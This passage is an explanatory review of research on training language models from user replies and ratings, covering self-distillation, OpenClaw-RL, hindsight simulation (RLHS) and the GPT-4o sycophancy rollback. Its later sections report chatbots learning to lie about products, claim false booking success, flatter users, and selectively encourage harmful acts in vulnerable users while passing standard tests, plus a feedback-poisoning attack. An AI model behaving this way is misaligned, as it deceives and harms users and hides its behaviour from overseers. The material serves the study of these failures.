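Users often give feedback in their follow-up messages. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. Of the messages after the first, 55% made a new request, 36% tried again with some feedback, 7% repeated the request and fewer than 2% expressed praise. After the fifth turn, 83% of user messages contained feedback on an earlier attempt. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*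 (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) found explicit feedback in as many as 30% of the conversations it labelled by hand.

### Scoring the same answer twice

A model can often write a better answer after reading a user's complaint about its first one. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, by Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, uses this ability to grade the first answer, without requiring the model to write a new one.

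Let $x$ be the conversation up to the request, $y$ the answer and $o$ the user's next message. The model computes the probability of each token in $y$ twice. The first time it sees only $x$, as it did when it wrote the answer. The second time, the prompt also contains $o$, with a note that this is a future message from the user and should guide the answer. The credit for token $i$ is the change in its log-probability:

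$$A_i=\log\frac{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,o,\,y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i\mid x,\,y_{<i})}.$$

The policy gradient then uses this credit in place of a reward. It raises the probability of tokens that the user's reply makes more likely and lowers the probability of those it makes less likely.

In the paper's example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers, "YES, water is wet," and the user complains, "I said YES or NO only." The table uses invented probabilities to show the calculation.

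| Token | Probability without the reply | Probability with the reply | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| YES | 0.80 | 0.88 | +0.10 |
| , | 0.60 | 0.03 | −3.00 |
| water | 0.90 | 0.72 | −0.22 |
| is | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| wet | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 |
| . | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 |

The method assigns nearly all the blame to the comma, where the model kept writing when it should have stopped. The later words get little blame because each token's probability depends on the earlier tokens, and "is wet" is a natural continuation of "YES, water". Unlike a thumbs-down, the complaint gives the correct YES positive credit. The method also needs no reward model, value network or rule for dividing a single score among tokens.

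The method is a form of self-distillation. Distillation trains one model, the student, to match the token probabilities of another, the teacher. In self-distillation both are the same model, but the teacher sees something extra, in this case the reply. With $\bar\pi$ for the teacher, which stays fixed during each update, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<i})\,\big\|\,\bar\pi(\cdot\mid x,o,y_{<i})\big).$$

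This loss compares the probabilities of every possible next token, while the credit in the table is computed only for the token the model wrote. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that the two give the same gradient on average when the current model wrote the answer, and they use the simpler version in their experiments.

### A reply as an instruction and as evidence

The paper also links the credit to a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, which stands for how much the user values the answer. The result needs two strong assumptions. One is that users choose their next message according to how rewarding it is to continue the conversation that way:

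$$p(o\mid x,y)=\frac{p(o\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y,o)}}{Z(x,y)}.$$

Here $p(o\mid x)$ is the chance of the message before anyone knows the answer, and the average of $r(x,y,o)$ over the user's possible replies is $r(x,y)$. The other assumption is that a model with the reply in its prompt follows Bayes' rule, so that $\pi(y\mid x,o)$ equals $\pi(y\mid x)\,p(o\mid x,y)/p(o\mid x)$. The average credit for a whole answer is then

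$$\mathbb{E}_{o}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x,o)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]=r(x,y)-\log Z(x,y).$$

Kleine Buening and colleagues call the assumptions idealised and offer the result as an interpretation. Even so, the result is weaker than it looks, because its normalising term depends on the answer, unlike the one in DPO. The term therefore doesn't cancel when two answers are compared, and the answer with the higher reward can still get the lower credit.

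The assumption about Bayes' rule also conflicts with the wet water example. Suppose the model writes the long answer half the time and a bare YES the other half, and users complain about the format after 60% of the long answers and, by mistake, after 2% of the bare ones. Under Bayes' rule, a complaint would raise the probability of the long answer from 50% to 97%. The long answer would therefore receive a credit of +0.66, and training would reinforce the long answers that users complain about.

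A model can treat a user's complaint as evidence of what it wrote or as an instruction for what to write. The feedback-conditional policy of Luo and colleagues treats it as evidence, because it learns to produce bad answers after unfavourable comments. Self-distillation works only if the model treats the complaint as an instruction, which the note in the prompt is meant to make it do. The case for self-distillation therefore rests on its experiments.

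### Training on real conversations

The main experiment used WildFeedback, a selection of about 20,000 WildChat conversations that show signs of dissatisfaction, correction or revision. About 6,000 of them contained no reply to the first answer. The other 14,000 supplied about 50,000 exchanges, each with a request, an answer and the user's next message. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the data was off-policy for all four models being trained, and the paper acknowledges that this biases the update.

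The table shows scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model follows explicit instructions, such as a word limit, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge. The training was self-distillation on WildFeedback in all but the last two rows.

| Model | AlpacaEval | IFEval | Arena-Hard, mathematics and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
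| Qwen3 8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, supervised | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
| Qwen3 8B, unselected conversations | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3 4B, imitating the logged answers | 37.9 → 18.9 | 81.9 → 73.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 | 8.0 → 12.6 | 58.1 → 51.2 |

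Most of the gains are small, and the paper gives no margins of error. Qwen3 4B gained the most, 8.2 points on AlpacaEval, but the researchers had chosen the learning rate by trying several values on that model. The other three models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points. Any single figure is weaker evidence than the fact that all four models improved and none did much worse on other tests. The clearest loss was 1.2 points on mathematics and code for Qwen3 4B.

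When Qwen3 8B was trained on conversations drawn at random from WildChat instead of on WildFeedback, it kept about half of its gains on AlpacaEval and IFEval and lost 0.6 points on mathematics and code. Selecting conversations that contain feedback therefore helps, but the method still produces some gains without it. When a user changes the subject, the new message barely alters the probabilities of the old answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks for 27 × 4, and the credit stays close to zero throughout the email. In another, a user asks for a more formal email, and words such as "Hey" and "Just" receive strong negative credit.

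The last row rules out copying the logged answers as the source of the improvement, because ordinary fine-tuning on them roughly halved the AlpacaEval score. The paper says this fine-tuning lowered scores on every test, but its figures show creative writing rising from 8.0 to 12.6. A stricter control would pair each answer with a reply from another conversation to isolate what the replies contribute.

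### Adapting to one user

The same update can fit a model to a single person. Kleine Buening and colleagues used Qwen3 8B to simulate a user who likes concise, casual, beginner-friendly summaries, and trained Qwen3 4B on the simulated user's reactions. The trained model won more than 85% of comparisons with the original after 50 exchanges, and more than 95% after 200. These results matched or beat those of the original model with a full description of the user's taste in its prompt.

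In another run, the simulated user switched to wanting detailed, professional answers after 250 exchanges, and the model soon reversed what it had learned. A third experiment introduced three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 exchanges for each. The model learned the later preferences without losing the earlier ones.

These results probably overstate how quickly the method would adapt to a real person. The simulated user reacted to every answer and was instructed to comment only on the preferences in its profile. The judge had the same profile and was instructed to ignore factual accuracy, so a model could score 95% while its summaries became less accurate.

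Learning one user's taste is harmful if the same weights serve everyone. Jin and colleagues inferred from the histories of 5,000 WildChat users that 36% preferred concise answers and 50% preferred expansive ones, so training on one user's request for a shorter answer can make the model worse for another user. A developer can keep separate weights for each user, or put a description of the user in the prompt during training, as Jin and colleagues do, so that the model learns to give short answers to users who prefer them. The developer can also discard feedback that applies only to the user who gave it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to do this, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of its decisions.

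### Votes and corrections

*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that carries out tasks on the user's computer. The system treats approval or disapproval in the user's next message as an evaluative signal and advice as a directive signal, and it extracts the two separately. "Thanks, looks good" contains only an evaluative signal, while "You should have checked the file first" contains both, because it expresses disapproval and includes a way to do better.

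A judge model reads each answer together with what came next, either the user's reply or a program's output, and votes +1, −1 or 0. If it finds a useful correction, it also writes a short hint, and the system scores the original answer again with the hint in the prompt, as in self-distillation. Every turn the judge scores gets a vote, but that vote is a single number for the whole answer. Corrections are rarer and provide separate credit for every token.

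The loss for each token adds the two signals:

$$\mathcal{L}_i=w_{\text{vote}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{vote}}+w_{\text{corr}}\,\mathcal{L}_i^{\text{corr}},$$

with both weights set to 1. The vote term is the clipped objective from PPO. A live user sees only one answer, so the system has no group average to subtract and uses the vote itself as the advantage, which brings back the problem of the missing baseline.

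The correction term differs from the self-distillation described above in what it compares. At each position it takes the four tokens that the model considered most likely, whether or not the model wrote them. With $h$ for the hint and $w_v$ for token $v$'s share of the probability among those four, the credit is

$$A_v=w_v\;\mathrm{clip}\big(\log\pi(v\mid x,h,y_{<i})-\log\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(v\mid x,y_{<i}),\,-1,\,1\big).$$

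In the wet water example, the comma's change of −3.00 would count as −1. The marker that ends the answer is probably among the four most likely tokens after YES, so training would raise its probability directly instead of only by lowering the comma's. In the experiments, the assistant needed an average of 10.3 sessions to learn its users' preferences with four tokens per position, 20.2 with two, and 31.0 with only the token it had written.

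A vague or mistaken hint can push the teacher's probabilities far from the student's and make training unstable. The judge therefore writes three hints, and the system keeps the one that makes the teacher's most likely tokens overlap most with the student's. With a 32-billion-parameter model, training took 12.5 sessions with this selection and 16.1 with a hint chosen at random. Training on votes alone took 15.8, so randomly chosen hints did not speed up training.

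Four parts of the system run independently: the server that answers users, the users' own devices, the judge and the trainer. When a user sends a new message, the server starts on the next answer while the judge scores the previous one. The trainer updates the weights after every 16 samples, and the server switches to the new weights only at set points. Users never wait for training, and the answers in each batch come from weights that are only slightly out of date.

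The tests used three simulated users. A student wanted homework solutions without bold text, numbered lists or other signs of AI. A teaching assistant wanted grading comments of at least 100 tokens, and a teacher wanted warm phrases such as "well done!". A preference counted as learned once the assistant satisfied it in three sessions in a row before the user mentioned it. The table shows the average number of sessions this took with a 4-billion-parameter model. Mem0 and Cognee are memory tools that add stored information to the prompt without changing the model's weights.

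| Method | Three users sharing a model | A separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| Votes and corrections | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Votes only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Corrections only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee | 14.9 | 15.1 |

Combining the signals clearly beat using either alone. But for a single user, training worked no faster than a memory tool, whose notes a developer can inspect and delete. Wang and colleagues suggest that the shared model learned faster because the three goals were related, but it also received three users' worth of samples, which may fully explain the difference. All three preferences concern length or surface style, so the test doesn't show whether the method can teach an assistant to do a task correctly.

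### Whether the model can use the complaint

Both methods assume that the model gives better answers once it has seen the reply. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors tests this without any training. The table shows how often a revision fixed the error, for complaints ranging from less to more informative. A judge model that agreed well with human annotators on these cases decided whether the error was fixed.

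| What the simulated user pointed out | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% | 49% |
| That something was wrong | 90% | 60% |
| What was wrong | 93% | 66% |
| How to fix it | 96% | 81% |

Even a simple "that's wrong" helped, but the smaller model benefited far more when the user supplied the fix. The stronger model could already fix most of the errors without help, so the complaint added less.

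Studies of agents that learn from their surroundings, with no feedback from people, found the assumption less reliable. In *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on simulated customer-service tasks, using the results of its own actions as feedback. Seeing those results barely helped the teacher, which completed 30.1% of the tasks within four attempts, and the student it trained completed 29.4%. When the researchers also trained the model to predict the results of its actions, the teacher's rate rose to 46.7% and the student's to 38.7%. GRPO, which learned from actual task rewards, reached 33.3%.

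*Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a likely reason. Raw feedback often shows that an attempt failed but not which decision caused the failure, so the teacher has to identify the cause before it can correct anything. A user who writes "this doesn't work" creates the same problem. Written complaints are usually easier to interpret than an error code, but the Olmo models' small gains fit this explanation. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that their method works best when the starting model can reliably interpret the reply.

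The form of the feedback matters as well as its content. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, again without human feedback. In one version, the teacher saw a correct solution from another source; in the other, it saw a larger model's critique, which copied the student's correct steps word for word and rewrote the wrong ones.

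Average accuracy was 35.8% with the critique, 30.6% with the correct solution and 19.7% with GRPO. Each figure is from the checkpoint that scored best on the 30 test problems, so the critique's lead over the solution is uncertain. The token credits are more informative. A correct solution from elsewhere is worded differently from the student's, so the teacher penalised tokens throughout the student's work, even when all of it was right. The teacher also penalised correct steps when the feedback noted that they were correct but did not repeat them.

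If the same holds for conversation, when a user pastes in a rewritten email, the teacher would lower the probability of every phrase the user worded differently, including phrases that had nothing wrong with them. A correction such as "You put Thursday, it should be Friday" would affect less of the draft.

### When the reply changes the request

A user's next message can also add a requirement that wasn't in the first. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. The first recipe was a reasonable answer to the first message. After seeing the second message, the model would leave out the cheese, so training would discourage cheese in answers to people who never mentioned being vegan.

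In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) found signs of this effect when they trained two older 7-billion-parameter models to imitate new answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote to requests from WildChat. For some requests that had drawn a complaint, they also gave GPT-4o-mini the complaint. MT-Bench has short questions written by researchers, and WildBench has long, detailed requests from real users.

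| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praised and criticised answers | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint hidden | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| New answers after complaints, complaint shown | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

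Showing the user's complaint to the model that wrote the new answers gave the best results on short questions but much worse ones on detailed requests. Liu and colleagues suggest that learning to guess what users leave unsaid makes a model follow clear instructions less closely. In a direct comparison, a reward model scored the new answers written with the complaint higher only 48% of the time, even when its input included the complaint.

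Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute the conclusion that replies are a poor signal, because automatic judges often miss real corrections prompted by a complaint. In their tests on real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 89% of problems when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't, although the automatic check behind those figures agreed poorly with people. Their objection explains the 48% better than the WildBench result, because the requests in WildBench are new and its judge had no correction to miss. However, Liu and colleagues train a model to imitate another model's rewrites, and self-distillation doesn't seem to do the same damage. In experiments by Kleine Buening and colleagues, all four models followed explicit instructions slightly better after training.

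Jin and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to separate the value of the user's reply from everything else. They had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrite its answer in light of the user's complaint, then trained it with DPO to prefer the rewrite. An AI judge compared the results with ChatGPT's original answers.

| Training | Win rate against ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| None | 32.5% |
| Prefer a new answer written without the complaint | 46.3% |
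| Prefer a rewrite based on the complaint | 52.0% |

Most of the improvement came from new answers alone, which gained 13.8 points. Including the complaint added another 5.7, but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval. The gains also depended on using a reward model to discard poor rewrites and unsuitable prompts. When the model was trained with complaints, this filtering raised its improvement on the user-based tests from 2.5 points to 23.4. Ten people preferred the best version to the original Llama model in 72.6% of comparisons.

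A reply may also concern something other than the latest answer, although Liu and colleagues and Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that it concerns that answer. If the assistant misunderstood which meeting to move and the user notices three turns later, the latest answer may be a good continuation of a conversation that had already gone wrong. *CARE* (2026), which trains customer-service agents, therefore uses a diagnosis of each failure to find the first wrong decision and corrects the model only there. It leaves out the later turns because a corrected model would not have reached them.

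### Users who leave, make mistakes or mislead

The last answer in a conversation gets no reply, so a model can't learn from it this way, whether the user left satisfied or gave up. In the WildChat conversations that Jin and colleagues sorted, 27% of user messages were the first in their conversation, so about 27% of answers must have been the last.

Learning from users' replies can bias training because satisfied users may leave without replying. Suppose 100 users receive a short draft, 85 are satisfied and leave, and 15 ask for more detail. Every reply favours a longer draft, although most users liked the short one. If the developer keeps collecting replies to the latest model, users will complain when drafts get too long, and training on those complaints will make the drafts shorter again. A fixed log can't correct the bias this way because it contains no replies to the newer drafts.

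Jin and colleagues offer a substitute for feedback when a request receives none. A model summarises the user's tastes from earlier conversations, and a reward model uses the summary to rank 64 possible answers. Training on these rankings gave a win rate of 51.3% against ChatGPT, compared with 47.9% for the same procedure without the summary, so the reward model accounted for most of the performance. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) instead judged a chatbot's messages by what users did next, such as whether their later messages were long or joyful. This improved the chatbot, but its behaviour depended on which signal the researchers chose.

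Praise is also a poor guide because users may give it to encourage a model to produce harmful answers. Liu and colleagues found that many users did this in a collection of conversations from a site where people test chatbots. Using a model to identify feedback adds errors. On fully labelled conversations, GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. Self-distillation avoids this step, but an encouraging reply to a harmful answer can still reinforce that answer.

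Users can also be sincerely wrong. Suppose the assistant correctly states that Venus has no moons and the user insists that it has two. If the model would keep its answer after reading the reply, the credits stay small and little changes. If it would switch to the user's claim, self-distillation trains it to make that false claim before anyone has objected. The method therefore strengthens any tendency the model already has to defer to users. Kleine Buening and colleagues tested replies unrelated to the answer, but not mistaken ones.

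A determined user could exploit this kind of training. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user, using only prompts and upvotes or downvotes, could make a model trained on that feedback give everyone invented facts, false financial news and insecure code. A written reply gives an attacker more control than a vote because it can state the claim to add. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish honest from hostile feedback, and suggest adding principles to the prompt that presents the reply. Wang and colleagues call for stronger filtering of the training data.

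However, a model used as a filter can misjudge corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash choose between a revision that fixed an error and one that didn't. It chose correctly 88% of the time when it could have fixed the error on its own, but only 72% of the time when it would have needed the user's complaint. Such a filter is therefore most likely to discard the corrections that the model could not have made without the user.

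## Judging an answer after its consequences are known

Users can complain only about faults they have noticed. A customer may thank an assistant for its advice on televisions and discover a week later that the one they bought lacks the resolution they wanted. The thanks were sincere, but they were based on a prediction of how the purchase would turn out, which the assistant had influenced. In a hindsight judgment, the person judges the answer after learning what happened. This differs from hindsight conditioning, which gives the model the verdict on an answer rather than giving the judge the outcome.

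### A television without 8K resolution

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who needs a television with 8K resolution. A chatbot can see the specifications of the three televisions on offer, none of which has 8K, but the customer has to ask for them. A chatbot trained on customers' immediate approval claims that two of them have 8K, so the customer buys one and gives the service a high rating, but ends up with a television that lacks 8K. If the chatbot tells the truth, the customer buys nothing, which is a better result but gives the customer little reason for a high rating.

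The paper defines two values that come apart in this case. Let $z$ be the customer's state of mind after the conversation, $s$ the facts about the world, and $U(s,z)$ the benefit the customer can expect from the decisions they will make in that state of mind if the facts are $s$. Then

$$V_{\text{foresight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b(\cdot\mid z)}\big[U(s,z)\big],\qquad V_{\text{hindsight}}(z)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P_W}\big[U(s,z)\big].$$

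The foresight value uses the customer's own beliefs about the facts, $b$, while the hindsight value uses a separate world model's predictions of what will happen, $P_W$. The customer's state of mind affects what the customer does in both, but it affects how well the decision appears to turn out only in the foresight value.

Suppose a suitable television is worth 1 to the customer, an unsuitable one −1, and no television 0. A customer who is 90% sure of the chatbot's claim expects a value of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 from buying the television.

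| Chatbot's answer | Customer's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value, facts known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of them have 8K (false) | Buys one | 0.8 | −1 |
| None of them has 8K (true) | Leaves | 0 | 0 |

Training on the foresight value favours the false claim, and favours it more the more convincing it is.

Real customers take time to discover what they have bought, so Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, the method of Liang and colleagues, has a language model simulate the outcome and shows it to the judge before the judge gives feedback. The simulator can be wrong. If it reports the opposite of the truth 30% of the time, buying one of these televisions has an average simulated value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.4. That understates the harm, but it is still below 0, so the honest answer still scores higher. As with random label flips, the ranking stays correct at any error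 rate below 50%.

This works only if the simulated outcome does not depend on what the chatbot said. If the simulator is given the conversation and treats the claim as true, as the customer does, the purchase is worth 0.8 again. Liang and colleagues suggest leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt. The chatbot's words then still influence which television the customer buys, but exaggeration can't improve the simulated outcome.

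Independence doesn't protect against systematic errors. If the simulator overrates one brand, the chatbot can get higher ratings by recommending that brand, without making any false claim about it. The judge also reads the conversation alongside the outcome, so a pleasant manner may still raise the rating.

### Training with simulated customers

Liang and colleagues tested the method on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. Each scenario offered three options, each with a price and eight features. For each task they collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and kept 1,200 scenarios for testing. The chatbots were Llama models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, trained with PPO or DPO. In place of real customers, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model compared conversations with two shops. It also simulated the outcomes.

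In ordinary training, the judge received only the conversations. Training with partial hindsight also told it whether the item the customer bought met their requirement.

The researchers scored each decision by its utility to the customer. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable item scores −1. Buying a suitable item scores the lowest price among the suitable options divided by the price paid. If two suitable televisions cost $1,438 and $1,860, the cheaper one scores 1 and the more expensive one 0.77. The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter chatbot in the shopping task, with satisfaction rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

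| Training | Feedback | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | After a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO | After an outcome simulated by the chatbot's own base model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Only buying an unsuitable product scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers did so. They would have been better off buying nothing, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. As training on immediate feedback continued, satisfaction rose and utility fell. The same happened in the other two tasks.

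Hindsight raised the average utility to 0.18, which is positive but far from 1. The highest possible average is also below 1 because some scenarios contain no suitable item. The last row supports the argument about imperfect simulators, because the smaller model simulated outcomes less accurately and still removed most of the harm.

A follow-up, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), took the cheapest item in each scenario and varied what the shopping chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. Another language model then classified the chatbot's claims. The figures are for the 8-billion-parameter chatbot, before and after training on immediate satisfaction.

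| What the chatbot knew | Claimed the item had the feature, before | Claimed it, after |
|---|---|---|
| The item has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The listing doesn't specify | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The item lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The researchers also estimated the chatbot's beliefs from its answers to multiple-choice questions. They concluded that training had weakened the link between the facts and its claims more than it had confused the chatbot about the facts. Better information about the products would therefore not have solved the problem.

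The effects of the shopping task carried over to general tests of truthfulness, although the training included no other data. *RLHS* reports these scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Test | Original model | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM, average accuracy on hallucination tasks | 44% | 43% | 50% |
| HaluEval, spotting false answers | 57% | 50% | 58% |
| HaluEval, spotting false dialogue | 58% | 57% | 62% |
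| HaluEval, spotting false summaries | 58% | 51% | 60% |
| TrustLLM, answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 68.5% | 70.0% | 66.7% |

Hindsight training scored highest on every line and on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. On HaluEval, its gains over the original model were only 1 to 4 points, and the paper gives no margins of error. The 7-point losses from immediate feedback are clearer, and they suggest that learning to please shoppers can make a model less reliable on unrelated tasks.

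### What people showed

No person supplied the feedback in those training runs, but 200 participants later each went through one shopping scenario with one of two finished chatbots, both trained with DPO. They asked about the required feature or the price, received prepared answers, decided whether to buy and rated the service. Buyers then learned whether the item met their requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers also chose whether to keep or return the item. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

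| Measure | Immediate feedback | Hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

With about 100 people per chatbot, the first ratings of the two chatbots differed by 0.05, with a margin of error of nearly 0.3. A developer choosing between them by these on-the-spot ratings would in effect have chosen at random. The second ratings differed by 1.06, with a margin of about 0.4.

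First ratings were also unrelated to utility for the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, but were significantly correlated with it for the other chatbot. First ratings are therefore more informative when the assistant is already honest and developers need them least.

The study is good evidence that the deception works on people and that they resent it later. It is weaker evidence about hindsight in ordinary life, because the participants spent none of their own money, there were only ten scenarios, and the outcome was a plain statement about a requirement the researchers had given them. No one trained a chatbot on the participants' second ratings.

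In a separate check, 30 participants chose between two shops in each of ten scenarios, and the simulated customer's choice matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but with only ten scenarios, the true rate of agreement could be as low as about 70%.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

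OpenAI trains such models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests before release gave little warning of the model's sycophancy. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model based on users' reactions. Its live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. A model trained partly on thumbs ratings has an advantage in these tests because they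 rely on the same kind of immediate approval.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. It changed the model's system prompt that night, and on Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI writes that user feedback, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, can favour agreeable answers and "likely" amplified the shift, but that the ratings are often useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It also says that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it has no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't compare the update with and without the ratings, so we can't tell from its account how much they contributed. The episode is better evidence about testing, since approval from users outweighed the doubts of people who had looked more closely.

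Meta's experience supports the suspicion about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. One chatbot learned to say goodbye because doing so earned heart reactions. Nie and colleagues found that models trained to predict user reactions relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, instead of on the quality of the latest answer.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025), it wrote that it had changed how it used feedback and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness, but it didn't describe the changes. It also wrote that it pays attention to whether users return daily, weekly or monthly. A return visit comes later than a thumbs-up but isn't necessarily a judgment made in hindsight. A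 user may return without ever learning that an answer was false, or because they have come to depend on the product.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment on training for user approval in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used KTO to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. Training ran in repeated rounds, each using new conversations generated by the latest version of the model.

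| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talk about personal problems | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on trying something harmful | The user doing it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

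The model had been through safety training and at first behaved well in nearly all cases, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

In the first setting, the researchers then let only 2% of users reward harmful support. The model learned to recognise those users from background information in the conversation, and it encouraged them while treating everyone else properly. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance of missing those users entirely. The model also scored the same on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

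Two remedies gave mixed results. Adding conventional safety data improved scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another language model remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings, but in the booking task the model learned to discourage the user from travelling instead of lying about the booking. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar danger in training models to be truthful, which can reward deception that is harder to detect.

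All these users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues concede that the setup for harmful advice was unrealistic, but they argue that the result matters if even a small minority of real users give such feedback. Hindsight would help more with a traveller who has no ticket, and eventually finds out, than with someone who hears only agreement about politics and may never see an outcome that exposes the flattery.

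In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 interactions with Anthropic's Claude that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Some of these conversations could distort a person's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for instance by confirming a story of persecution or writing messages for the user to send to a partner. Users rated these conversations above the average for all rated interactions.

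Ratings were well below average when the conversation showed that a user's actions or value judgments had been distorted. Some users sent a message Claude had drafted and then wrote that "it wasn't me". Low ratings were partly to be expected, because the signs the classifier looked for often included regret. Still, they fit the idea that approval falls once people see the consequences.

Conversations in which users had adopted false beliefs kept above-average ratings. In the researchers' examples, most of these users still held the belief after acting on it and losing money or relationships. A later judgment is no better than an immediate one if the user never recognizes the mistake from its consequences.

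The comparison is limited because each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Serious cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million Claude conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless answers. They used it to choose among up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts written to invite this kind of behaviour. Choosing by its scores did not change the rate of harmful answers much. The broader reward thus avoided the bias in the thumbs ratings but did little to correct the behaviour.

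### Luck, choices and long waits

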